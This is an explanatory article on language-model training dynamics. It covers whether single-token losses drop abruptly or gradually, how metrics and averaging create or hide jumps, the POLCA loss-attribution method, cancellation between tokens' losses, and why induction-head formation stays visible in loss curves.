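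It's also unclear how many tokens have a transition. Wang and colleagues have a category for tokens the model never learns, and their fits allow for rising losses, but they don't count either kind. The fifty additional curves they print are "high-signal" examples. In one of their tests on synthetic arithmetic, only 5,955 of 10,000 examples had a learning time within the observed range in both runs. The share in natural text may be quite different. They have published their code and the loss curves of a million tokens, so other researchers could count how many have a transition.

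### Late transitions aren't wider

When Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time, the average pulse was nearly the same in every group. But in the two-part toy model, a token with a learning time of 100,000 steps should have a pulse ten times as wide as one with a learning time of 10,000. The same would be true under any equation in which rarity slows the whole process by some factor, because the wait and the transition would both stretch by that factor.

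A further experiment with the arithmetic task gives more direct evidence against the toy model. In the toy model, doubling w from the start halves the learning time and doubles the height of the pulse. The experiment made examples with particular learning times more common partway through training. The learning times moved earlier, but the height of the pulses showed no consistent change.

Before the model learns a late token, it may spend most of the time building something else that predicting the token requires. Once that is in place, learning the token itself may take about as long as it does for early tokens. The equal transition widths could also be partly an artefact. A broad transition near the end of the run is still incomplete when training stops, so the fit may class the token as unlearned, which would leave mainly narrow transitions among the late ones.

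### Losses that rise as well as fall

Two years earlier, Chang and colleagues had found sudden changes in the loss on single tokens. Their five models had 124 million parameters and trained for a million steps, making several passes through 5.1 billion tokens of English web text. They fitted each token's loss with up to 25 connected straight segments, which could rise or fall, so they did not assume that each token has just one drop.

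A token's curve was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of the curves for other tokens. The runs differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training text, so a lucky batch can't explain a sudden change that recurs at about the same step in every run. Chang and colleagues conclude that some learning becomes possible only once the model has reached a certain state. This also fits the idea that the model must learn something else before it can predict the tokens it learns late.

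The predictions for some tokens got much worse before they got better. The researchers selected 269 tokens that were among the best predicted at the end of training and whose losses had also risen among the most along the way. For 92% of them, the loss suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. A single S-shaped drop can't describe such a curve. The researchers also found 32 tokens with a very high final loss and almost no rises. For 78% of these, the loss never moved more than 20% from its starting value. Both groups are tiny selections from a million tokens, so they don't show how common such curves are.

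The loss on a single prediction can rise even as the model improves. Early in training, a model gives common words such as "the" a high probability almost everywhere. When it learns that a noun nearly always follows a certain phrase, its predictions improve overall, but its loss rises in the rare cases where "the" follows instead.

This study judged suddenness on a logarithmic time axis. The checkpoints were 100 steps apart at first and 25,000 steps apart at the end. If the segments were evenly spaced on that axis, each covered roughly a 1.5-fold increase in steps. A "sudden" rise late in the run could therefore have lasted from step 400,000 to step 600,000, a fifth of all training.

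Other evidence points towards gradual learning. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* describes models of the OLMo 2 design trained on several amounts of data. Their losses on single tokens were noisy and had no obvious common shape, but a power law fitted a substantial fraction of them well. Wang and colleagues had rejected power laws for single tokens after looking at example curves. Neither result rules out the other, since a power law and an abrupt drop may fit a noisy curve with few checkpoints about equally well. A fairer test would fit both to part of each token's curve and see which better predicts the rest.

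The answer may also depend on the skill. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses simple classifiers to test for four kinds of information in one model's internal representations. For sentiment and moral content, tested with pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, accuracy went from chance to its plateau between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Accuracy rose more gradually for word order and for moral content that depends on several words together. But the classifiers worked from an average over all the words in a sentence, which loses their order, so the gradual rise may partly reflect the test.

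So the first premise of the averaging argument holds for some predictions in natural text, but probably not for all. None of these studies shows what share of tokens is learned in short transitions, or what share of the total fall in loss comes from them.

### How a measurement can create or hide a jump

Much of the debate about sudden learning concerns task scores rather than the loss. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps come from the choice of score. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case, a model may improve steadily at a task while a score that counts only fully correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. For a ten-token answer, raising the probability of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 0.1%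 to 11% to 60%.

Even continuous measures can disagree about whether a change is abrupt. Suppose a token has only one serious rival, and the model's log-odds for it (the logarithm of its probability divided by the rival's) rise at a constant rate from −10 to 10:

| Share of run completed | Log-odds | Loss | Probability | Ranked first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | 10.0 | 0.00005 | no |
| 25% | −5 | 5.0 | 0.007 | no |
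| 40% | −2 | 2.1 | 0.12 | no |
| 60% | 2 | 0.13 | 0.88 | yes |
| 75% | 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | yes |
| 100% | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | yes |

All four columns show the same change in the model. The loss falls steadily from the start for almost half the run, then levels off. The probability follows an S-curve, with most of the rise in a fifth of the run. Accuracy, which only records whether the right token ranks first, jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through.

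Some jumps persist when researchers switch to a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. All three began to improve only once the model's pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. This is good evidence that the change isn't just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. But the paper plots the scores against loss rather than training steps. Late in training, loss falls so slowly that a seemingly sharp improvement on such a plot may be spread over a large part of the run.

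The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison of published models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The comparison covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on the other six. But it used finished models, so it wouldn't show a sudden change during a single training run.

A logarithmic time axis can make a learning curve appear to have a plateau when it has none. If a skill has only one missing part, its strength follows 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is a constant, and it improves fastest at the first step. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve looks flat at first, then climbs and levels off. The slope on this axis is the ordinary slope multiplied by t, so early progress looks slower than it was and late progress looks faster. On an axis from step 100 to step 100,000, a change that takes the second half of training fills only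 a tenth of the plot.

In the two-part toy model, every skill's learning curve has the same shape on a logarithmic axis, because changing w only shifts the curve sideways. On a linear axis, the curves for later skills are broader. If the pulses that Wang and colleagues found all last the same number of training steps, the late ones would look much sharper than the early ones on a logarithmic plot.

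Averaging over runs hides jumps just as averaging over tokens does. Suppose a skill takes 200 steps to go from 10% to 90% in every run, but the step at which it is learned varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps. The average over many runs then takes about 2,600 steps to cover the same range. This can matter a great deal for whole tasks, but it may not matter much for single tokens, since both Wang and colleagues and Chang and colleagues found similar curves across runs.

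*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition with different random seeds and tested them on sums of lengths not in the training data. The scores fell into separate clusters, so the average described hardly any of the models. The clusters remained when the paper replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

Fu and colleagues saw a similar split when they trained transformers on three-digit addition. With one seed, accuracy on new sums jumped between 1.5 and 2 billion tokens into training, but with another seed and the same optimiser, it never rose above chance. An average of the two runs would show a jump half as high, which happened in neither.

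## When one prediction needs several skills, or skills compete

So far, the steps have been hard to see only because the model learns different skills at different times. Plotting each token's loss separately removes this blur. Two other sources of blur, overlap and cancellation, are harder to remove. In overlap, predicting a single token takes several skills, so even that token's loss is a mixture. In cancellation, an update improves predictions on some text but worsens them on other text, and the mean loss shows only the net change.

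### One word, three skills

Consider the last word of "The composer grew up near Warsaw, the capital of Poland", and suppose that "Poland" is one token in a vocabulary of 50,000. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 10.8 on it. To do better, the model can use syntax (a name usually follows "the capital of"), topic (the name is probably a country's) and a fact (Warsaw is the capital of Poland). Suppose that syntax narrows the choice to 5,000 names, that topic narrows it to 200 countries, and that the fact raises the probability of "Poland" to 0.9:

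| Step | Skill learned | Probability of "Poland" | Loss | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.00002 | 10.8 | |
| 1,000 | syntax | 0.0002 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | topic | 0.005 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 40,000 | fact | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.2 |

Each skill multiplies the probability, and because the loss is logarithmic, the drops in loss add up. If each drop is short, the loss curve looks like a staircase with three steps. But knowing the fact may consist of a dozen weaker associations, such as links between Warsaw and Europe or Polish surnames. If the model learns these one by one between training steps 5,000 and 40,000, the last drop will be gradual, even if each association forms abruptly.

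The size of each drop in loss also depends on the order in which the model learns the skills. If a model linked "Warsaw" with "Poland" first, its loss might fall from 10.8 to below 1 at once, and learning syntax and topic would then reduce it only slightly.

For some tokens, the loss may instead not fall until the model has learned every skill the prediction needs. Wang and colleagues assume this when they explain why learning times follow a power law, with a token becoming easy only when the model has learned the last regularity it depends on. The loss on "Poland" would then drop once, late in training. In the tasks with two hidden bits that Minniti and colleagues built, the loss fell once for each bit, which is more like the staircase. Fitting a single S-shaped curve can't distinguish these cases. Fitted to the staircase above, the curve would mostly follow the large drop at step 40,000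 and treat the two early ones as noise.

Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. The terms come from genetics, where some traits, such as cystic fibrosis, depend on a single gene and others on many. Most of the tokens they tested on Pythia models seem to be polygenic, some much more so than others, but the loss on a few dropped abruptly at one model size.

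They caution that an apparent jump could be noise, because they had only one model of each size, and that the terms presuppose that the model learns discrete skills. If most curves are gradual, it could be simpler to say that learning is smooth than that nearly every token depends on many hidden skills. Without an independent way to divide up a token's loss, anyone can call a gradual curve polygenic after the fact, and no token-level curve could count against the idea.

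### Dividing a token's loss by direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues (ICLR 2026) propose a method called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). A model with 40 million weights is a point in a space of 40 million dimensions, and training moves that point. We can split any movement into parts along perpendicular directions, just as a walk north-east is part north and part east. If learning a skill means moving in a particular direction, the part of the loss change that comes from that direction should show when the model learned the skill, even if other changes affected the loss on the same token.

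The method has three steps:

1. **Choose the directions.** At regular points in training, find the direction in which the mean loss curves most strongly, among those perpendicular to the directions already chosen. (Mathematically, this is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, after removing the earlier directions.) The weights often just bounce back and forth along such directions, so discard any along which the mean loss rose over the whole run.
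2. **Attribute the loss changes.** Between two checkpoints, the change in a token's loss that comes from one direction is roughly the slope of that token's loss along the direction, times the distance the weights moved along it. A small correction accounts for curvature. Adding up these changes over the run gives the token a separate curve for each direction.
3. **Cluster the curves.** For each direction, discard the tokens whose loss rose along it and group the others by the shape of their curves. A token can belong to different groups in different directions, so "Poland" could join one group for its syntax and another for the fact.

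Suppose the weights move 0.1 along one direction, where the slope of a token's loss is −2, and 0.05 along another, where the slope is 3. The first movement changes the loss by −0.2 and the second by +0.15. The token's loss falls by only 0.05, so its ordinary loss curve looks almost flat, while POLCA shows the two larger changes separately.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested this on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each digit has a position in the sum, and some digits also need a 1 carried over from the column to the right. When the researchers grouped the digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the digits' positions but not whether they needed a carry. Even in the group richest in carries, only 51% of the digits needed one. With random digits, a carry reaches the tens column in 45% of sums and the hundreds column in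 about half, so 51% is close to what we'd get by picking digits from these columns at random. When they used POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best group needed a carry.

The 97% figure is the best result from up to 50 directions, whereas the ordinary losses gave only one set of groups. The extra attempts can't explain the whole gap, because a measure based on squared gradients used the same directions and reached only 66%. But the choice of directions matters less here than one might expect, since even random directions gave 90%.

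The choice matters much more for late changes. The researchers located where each curve's slope changes most within 100 steps. They counted a group as having a "hidden breakthrough" if this point came, on average, after step 1,000, when the mean loss had already levelled off. They found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of the POLCA groups, compared with 3.1% for random directions and none for ordinary losses. However, even a curve that bends gently has a point where its slope changes most, so the count is better evidence that changes happen late than that they are abrupt.

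### From addition to Wikipedia

The same researchers then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They computed 30 directions and discarded four along which the mean loss rose. They labelled each group of tokens by the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it. A label counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of the group. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one group with a simple label.

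One group consisted mainly of predictions of "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Its curve along one direction changed suddenly, while the average of its ordinary losses stayed smooth. But the 22 directions are those with a recognisable group, whether or not that group shows abrupt learning. The 35.5% figure comes from the addition task, and the evidence of hidden breakthroughs in English consists of selected examples.

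A jump along one direction also isn't necessarily a jump in what the model can do. In the example with slopes of −2 and 3, we could have chosen one direction along the weights' path and the other perpendicular to it. The first would then account for the whole fall of 0.05 and the second for nothing, because the weights didn't move along it. The model is the same, but only the original choice of directions shows two large changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice as an open question, and point out that several skills may share a direction. To get stronger evidence that a direction corresponds to one skill, we could move a trained model's weights back along it and check whether the model loses only that skill.

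The method also needs frequent checkpoints. The curves for the Wikipedia model required one every 200 steps, five times as often as in most of a Pythia run, and the addition model required them far more often still. Calculating the directions for large models also takes a lot of compute, although the researchers expect choices that need less to work nearly as well. They also tuned the clustering settings on the addition task, where they knew the right answer.

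### Why ordinary losses showed only early breakthroughs

Kangaslahti and colleagues also grouped the Wikipedia tokens by their ordinary losses, and these groups showed breakthroughs only very early in training. Wang and colleagues fitted curves to the losses of single tokens, and these curves showed drops throughout training. Since both used ordinary losses on natural text, the results seem to conflict.

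The most likely explanation is that the Wikipedia model trained only briefly. It was trained on 115 million tokens, which a Pythia model processes in 55 steps. Wang and colleagues' main model was trained on about 2,600 times as many. The Wikipedia model's learning rate was also very low. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model of similar size, with 37 million parameters, at a peak learning rate 97 times as high. Adam-type optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the Wikipedia model's 14,000 steps allowed about as much movement as 144 steps at that higher rate. Late points in the Wikipedia run may therefore correspond to very early points in the others.

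Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' fits also reproduced the slope of the mean loss for a model with only 19 million parameters, but that model saw 26 times as much text as the Wikipedia model. The kind of text may also matter. In their main run, the tokens learned latest on average were in code, which Wikipedia articles rarely contain.

The two methods also err in opposite directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues required at least 300 tokens in a group, or 2.4% of their test text. A skill that affects fewer tokens can't form a group, and models tend to learn rare skills late. Overlap makes this worse, because tokens that share a late skill but differ in their other skills have different loss curves, so they may end up in different groups. Fitting an S-shaped curve to every token, by contrast, can assign a learning time to a token that improved gradually.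 Grouping the loss curves that Wang and colleagues have published would test this directly, without training a new model.

### When progress on some text undoes progress on other text

The tokens POLCA discards are evidence of cancellation. Along the average direction, the loss rose for 53% of test tokens in the Wikipedia model and 47% in the addition model. The researchers kept only directions along which the mean loss fell, so the decreases must have outweighed these increases.

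For some of the groups, the loss even changed in opposite ways. Along one direction, the loss on phrases that describe the noun before them, like "the capital of Poland" in the example above, rose when the loss fell on similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list, and vice versa. This makes sense because both can follow a comma, so a model that assigns more probability to a description there must assign less to a list item.

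A model can also get worse at something it learned early. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested Pythia models on artificial text that matched real text only in its word frequencies or word-pair frequencies. The loss on this text fell steeply and then partly rose again, presumably because the models had come to rely on longer patterns that it didn't contain. Such a reversal can last, and *Rho-1* (2024), which fits a straight line to each token's loss during training, puts tokens whose loss rises by more than 0.2 in a separate category.

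Mircea and colleagues argue that cancellation explains a bend in the loss curve itself. They trained six models with 14 to 472 million parameters and plotted loss against steps, with both axes logarithmic. Each curve followed one straight line and then a much flatter one, a change they call loss deceleration. After the bend, the loss at step T is approximately

L(T) ≈ L_d · (t_d/T)^r

where t_d is the step at the bend, L_d is the loss there, and r is the steepness of the flatter line. The learning rate stayed constant after the first 2,000 steps, so cutting it can't have caused the slowdown. But these fits set the floor of the loss to zero. A power law with a floor also flattens on such a plot, though more gradually, so part of the bend may just be the loss approaching its floor.

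To measure cancellation, they compared the loss on each token at one checkpoint with the loss at a checkpoint twice as far into training. If Δᵢ is the change for token i, the interference is

D = 1 − |Σ Δᵢ| / Σ |Δᵢ|

D is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 if the rises and falls cancel completely. When D is 0.5, 75% of the total movement is downward and 25% is upward. When D is 0.95, the split is 52.5% to 47.5%. If M is the average absolute change, the mean loss changes by M · (1 − D).

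Around the bend, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. Before the bend, the mean loss was changing by about 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 with each doubling of the steps, and afterwards by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Smaller changes account for a factor of 1.5 in this 15-fold slowdown, and more cancellation accounts for a factor of 10. In this state, which Mircea and colleagues call zero-sum learning, the tokens' losses still change a great deal, but increases for some tokens cancel almost all of the decreases for others.

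### Does the conflict cause the slowdown?

The formula M · (1 − D) holds by definition, so it describes the slowdown without explaining it. Noise could also produce a high D. For example, if the loss on each token changes at random between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the mean falls by 0.025, D is 0.94 even though no skills conflict. Mircea and colleagues found less interference when they compared checkpoints further apart, as we'd expect if many of the changes are random and soon reverse.

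Noise can't be the full explanation, because Chang and colleagues found that the loss on the same tokens rises at about the same time in separate runs. Averaging each token's loss over several runs would help distinguish noise from conflict between skills. With ten runs, the noise in the example would shrink by a factor of about three and D would fall from 0.94 to 0.80, whereas a conflict that recurs in every run would keep D high. The repeated runs in PolyPythias could provide the data.

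Mircea and colleagues' main evidence for a real conflict comes from the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect each token's loss. As the loss began to fall more slowly, the gradients of different tokens became almost completely opposed, and this accounted for most of the interference between their losses. The loss also became flatter along the update directions after the bend, which makes it less likely that the updates had grown too large and were overshooting the best values for some tokens.

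Opposed gradients could still be a result of the slowdown. At any minimum of the mean loss, the tokens' gradients cancel exactly, however the model got there. Once training has made every change that lowers the loss on all tokens, the gradients will be opposed because any remaining change that lowers the loss on some tokens raises it on others.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) show how trade-offs can arise as a network learns finer distinctions. They trained a small network like Saxe's on the properties of animals and plants, and measured how each example affects the loss on others. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow". Once it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". They confirmed this by retraining the network without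 "dog". If language models also learn broad distinctions first, training on one text may improve a model's predictions on another early in training and worsen them later, depending partly on what the model is learning at the time.

*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) offers another explanation for why loss falls quickly and then slowly, based on the growth of the weights. Each weight matrix combines patterns whose strengths are called singular values. The distribution of these strengths can change considerably early in training, but it stays nearly fixed once the weights have grown, which limits how fast the loss can fall. The paper's proof relies on conditions that may not hold at the start of training. Both explanations could be partly right, because once the distribution is nearly fixed, further training may only be able to lower the loss on some tokens by raising it on others.

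Agreement between gradients seems to matter at the start of learning. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), models with random starting weights learned to predict time series, such as sequences of measurements. Their gradients on different examples hardly agreed until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, when their loss also began to fall. Models already trained on language had gradients that agreed from the first step, and they improved immediately. This links agreement with fast progress, but showing that conflict causes the later slowdown would require reducing the conflict directly and seeing whether the loss falls faster.

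### What changes in larger models

The bend looks different in larger models. These figures follow from the curves that Mircea and colleagues fitted to three of their own models and to OLMo-7B:

| Model | Step at the bend | Loss at the bend | Fall per doubling of steps, before | Fall per doubling of steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 11% | 0.9% |
| 144M | 6,000 | 3.25 | 14% | 1.6% |
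| 472M | 4,600 | 3.16 | 15% | 2.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 18% | 3.6% |

Larger models reach a lower loss before the bend and improve faster after it, but their bend is less sharp. In the fitted curves, 80% of the change in slope happens while the number of steps grows by a factor of 2.4 for the 14M model and 28 for OLMo-7B. The bend is therefore a weak candidate for a stage boundary in large models, even though it is visible in the aggregate curve.

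Much of the larger models' advantage at the bend is present almost from the start of training. By step 32, the 37M model was already 0.76 ahead of the 14M model, and by step 4,096 the gap had shrunk to 0.43. Less interference better explains what happens after the bend, where the larger models did show less interference between token losses, although their gradients were more opposed on average. Mircea and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more weights on which the gradients of different tokens still agree, so it has more ways to improve many predictions at once. They couldn't test this on the OLMo models, which had too few early checkpoints.

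Increasing model size may help most with rare skills. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added two artificial tasks to the ordinary training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were comparing two tokens according to a hidden ranking and doing modular addition with made-up symbols. The larger models learned the tasks even when they appeared too rarely in the text for the smaller models to learn them.

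To explain why, they analysed a simpler network with room for only a limited number of features. Such a network keeps the features that score highest when the task's frequency is multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. A minor feature of a common task can therefore push out the main feature of a rare one. A small network learns a little from each example of the rare task, but updates for the common tasks undo this learning before the next such example arrives. A larger network has room for the common tasks' features, so these tasks soon stop producing strong updates, and progress on the rare task can build up.

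Two results suggest that something similar happens in language models. The model learned the task less well when the same total number of comparison examples came in larger, less frequent batches, as we'd expect if it forgets between batches. The researchers also measured how strongly ordinary text pushed the relevant weights along the direction that mattered for the task. On a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction, the overlap in the 20M model was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so other text kept moving the weights that the task needed. In the 1B model, the average was almost exactly zero.

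Made-up tasks may exaggerate this problem, because a rare skill in real text often shares components with common ones. A model that rarely sees Portuguese can still use much of what it has learned from Spanish. But where forgetting outweighs learning, the loss on the affected tokens goes up and down without settling at a lower level. The small model never completes the transition, so no way of dividing up the loss can reveal one.

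## Why the formation of induction heads stays visible

At least one abrupt change is visible in the loss curves of language models trained on ordinary text. Early in training, the loss briefly falls faster and then slows again, leaving a small bump in the curve. The model forms induction heads during the same period. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found this bump in models that trained on web pages, books and some Python code and saw each example only once. Later studies used synthetic data to reproduce the change under controlled conditions and explain it.

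### How two heads complete a repeated pair

In the text "Zora Quill sat down. Zora", with each word treated as one token, "Quill" is a good guess for the next token, even for a model that has never seen the name. But a single attention head can't easily find it. A head selects which earlier positions to read by comparing the current token with each earlier one. It can match the second "Zora" to the first, but "Quill" is one position later, and nothing in the token "Quill" shows that "Zora" came before it.

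Two heads in different layers solve the problem:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Quill" now also holds the information that the token before it was "Zora".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the second "Zora" with this copied information. It finds a match at "Quill", attends to that position and raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

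The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers test for it with random ones. They take a sequence of n random tokens, r₁ to rₙ, and show it to the model twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is

(1/n) · Σ (attention from the second copy of rᵢ to the token that followed rᵢ in the first copy)

A perfect induction head scores 1. With 50 random tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens scores about 0.01. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head only if it also copies, meaning its output makes the attended token more likely.

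### What the original study saw

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. They measured in-context learning, or how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window, which was also the only part of training in which the loss curve didn't flatten steadily.

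Models with a single layer showed neither the jump nor the bump. The small one-layer models trained on the same data, in the same order and with the same settings as the deeper ones, so the bump can't come from the data or the schedule alone. By contrast, when the engineers reduced weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero) at step 4,750, the loss curves of all the small models bent slightly, including the one-layer ones.

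Two interventions support the link with induction heads. In the first, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could compare the current token with a blend of an earlier token and the one before it, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In the second, the researchers removed induction heads from small, trained attention-only models, and almost all of the in-context learning disappeared.

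The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each model and didn't remove any heads. They also point out that some broader change, such as learning to combine information across layers, could produce both induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

The changes on single tokens are what we'd expect from copying. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the text and that the tokeniser splits into several pieces. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. So even here, losses on some tokens cancel part of the gains on others, but the gains clearly outweigh the losses.

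### Why the heads form suddenly

The previous-token head doesn't help with copying until a later head uses its output, and the later head can't find the right position until the earlier one works. They therefore strengthen each other, like the two parts of the toy model.

Synthetic tasks show the same pattern. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers had to label an item by copying a label from examples in the context. They first learned to pick at random between the two labels in the context. Then the loss suddenly dropped almost to zero, just as induction heads formed.

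Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced such a task to its essentials. They prove that if all the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer start at zero, training can move them in only 19 independent directions, however large the network is. In their experiments, only three of these directions mattered:

- The first makes each label attend to the item before it.
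- The second makes the item in question attend to the label that has the matching item attached.
- The third turns the retrieved label into the output.

When the researchers froze the other 16 directions, the induction head formed slightly sooner. They also prove that the three strengths grow in a fixed order. The proofs explain how a jump can arise, but they depend on the zero start and on data with no preferred tokens, so they don't show that a language model follows the same path.

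The jump doesn't seem to need a trigger in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each training sample contributed to a model's induction heads. The influential samples were spread evenly over training, even though the induction scores rose suddenly. During the jump, between steps 1,400 and 1,500, the researchers replaced the most influential samples with influential ones from earlier or later in training. The replacements also worked, and consistently did better than random samples. This fits the toy model, in which the sudden rise needs no change in the data.

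### Why averaging doesn't hide it

The formation of induction heads is visible in the loss curve because it affects so many tokens. Learning that Warsaw is the capital of Poland helps a model only in texts about Warsaw, but an induction head helps wherever a pair of tokens repeats.

Such repeats are common. To reduce a model's incentive to copy, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) left out the loss on every token that the model could have predicted by continuing an earlier repeat. This excluded 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion tokens, or 31.7%. Induction must help with a smaller share, since a model can predict many repeated pairs, such as "of the", without looking back.

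We can estimate the effect on the mean loss from the in-context learning score. The models in Olsson and colleagues' study read 8,192 tokens at a time, so 94% of positions come after the 500th. If these positions gained about as much as the 500th did, better use of context lowered the mean loss by about 0.25. If that drop came entirely from 31.7% of tokens, the loss on each of them fell by about 0.8 on average, which is modest for a single token.

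The speed of the change also helps keep it visible. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling of the training data. Under the power law from the earlier example, with an exponent of 0.3 and the loss still 1 above its floor, a doubling lowers the loss by 0.19. An extra drop of 0.25 in the same window more than doubles the rate of fall, so the curve bends visibly. If that drop were spread evenly over the doublings from 2.5 to 300 billion tokens, it would add only about 0.04 per doubling and look like part of the general decline.

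Induction heads form early in training, when the loss on everything else is also falling fast, and this makes the change harder to see. But the early timing probably also makes the change larger, because the model cannot yet predict many names and phrases in other ways and so gains more from copying them.

### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether the moment can be known before training starts. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, using different batch sizes (the number of text sequences per update) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence). For each model they fitted three straight segments to the best head's prefix-matching score and took the first corner, where the score begins its steep rise,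 as the emergence point. With six Pythia models added, the results followed the formula

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates before the heads emerge, B the batch size and C the context size.

The Pythia models trained with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048. The numerator is about 574,000, B^0.37 is about 13, and C^0.62 is about 113. This gives

U ≈ 574,000 / (13 · 113) ≈ 390 updates

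At 2.1 million tokens per update, induction heads should begin to form after about 0.8 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of the way through a Pythia run.

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces the updates by 35% and increases the tokens by 30%. So when each update covers more tokens, the heads appear earlier on a plot against steps but later on a plot against tokens.

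For six settings, Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three random seeds each, which lets us compare the formula with their averages:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

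The formula predicts the trend correctly and is off by at most 37%. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed values, but these values are token counts, U · B · C. Since B · C varies by a factor of thousands between models and appears in both values, the correlation would be high even if the formula for U were mediocre. A stricter test fits the formula to four fifths of the models and predicts the number of updates, U, for the rest. In five such tests, the formula accounted for 77% to 93% of the variation.

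Model size made no detectable difference to when induction heads formed. Given the uncertainty in the fit, a tenfold larger model could form them about a quarter sooner or a third later, but even that would be much smaller than the effect of batch or context size. This is unusual, since larger models learn many other things in fewer steps.

The formula doesn't seem to carry over exactly to other training setups. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per update. For that setup, the formula puts the change at about 0.4 billion tokens, but they report 1 to 3 billion. Their contexts were longer than any used to fit the formula, they marked the change differently, and the formula leaves out the learning rate and the type of text.

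The training data may greatly affect when induction heads finish forming. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three models with about a billion active parameters. The induction circuit reached its final size after about 6 billion tokens in the model trained on the Pile, the text collection used for Pythia, and after 20 to 23 billion in the two trained on DCLM, a set of filtered web pages. If the heads in the first model began to form at 0.8 billion tokens, as the formula predicts, they finished at more than seven times that count. This change is broad on a logarithmic axis, but it ends within the first 6 billion tokens, which is 2% of a Pythia run.

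The same paper warns that "the induction phase transition" has also come to mean a different event, when many heads start to direct most of their attention to the first token of the text. In the DCLM models, this shift reached its halfway point only after 264 and 419 billion tokens.

### How the text can soften the change

Aoyama and colleagues distinguish two effects on the curve of prefix-matching scores. Shifting moves the start of the rise, and slanting changes its steepness. A different batch size only shifts the curve. A smaller context does both, so the rise starts later and is less steep. Induction heads don't form at all with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. More than 95% of text chunks that short contain no repeated pair of tokens.

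A small context also means fewer tokens per update, so the researchers varied the number of repeats separately. They kept the batch size fixed, cut natural text into chunks of 64 tokens, and chose chunks so that a set percentage contained at least one repeated pair. Fewer repeats made the rise flatter but didn't significantly change its starting point. When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeat, no induction heads formed.

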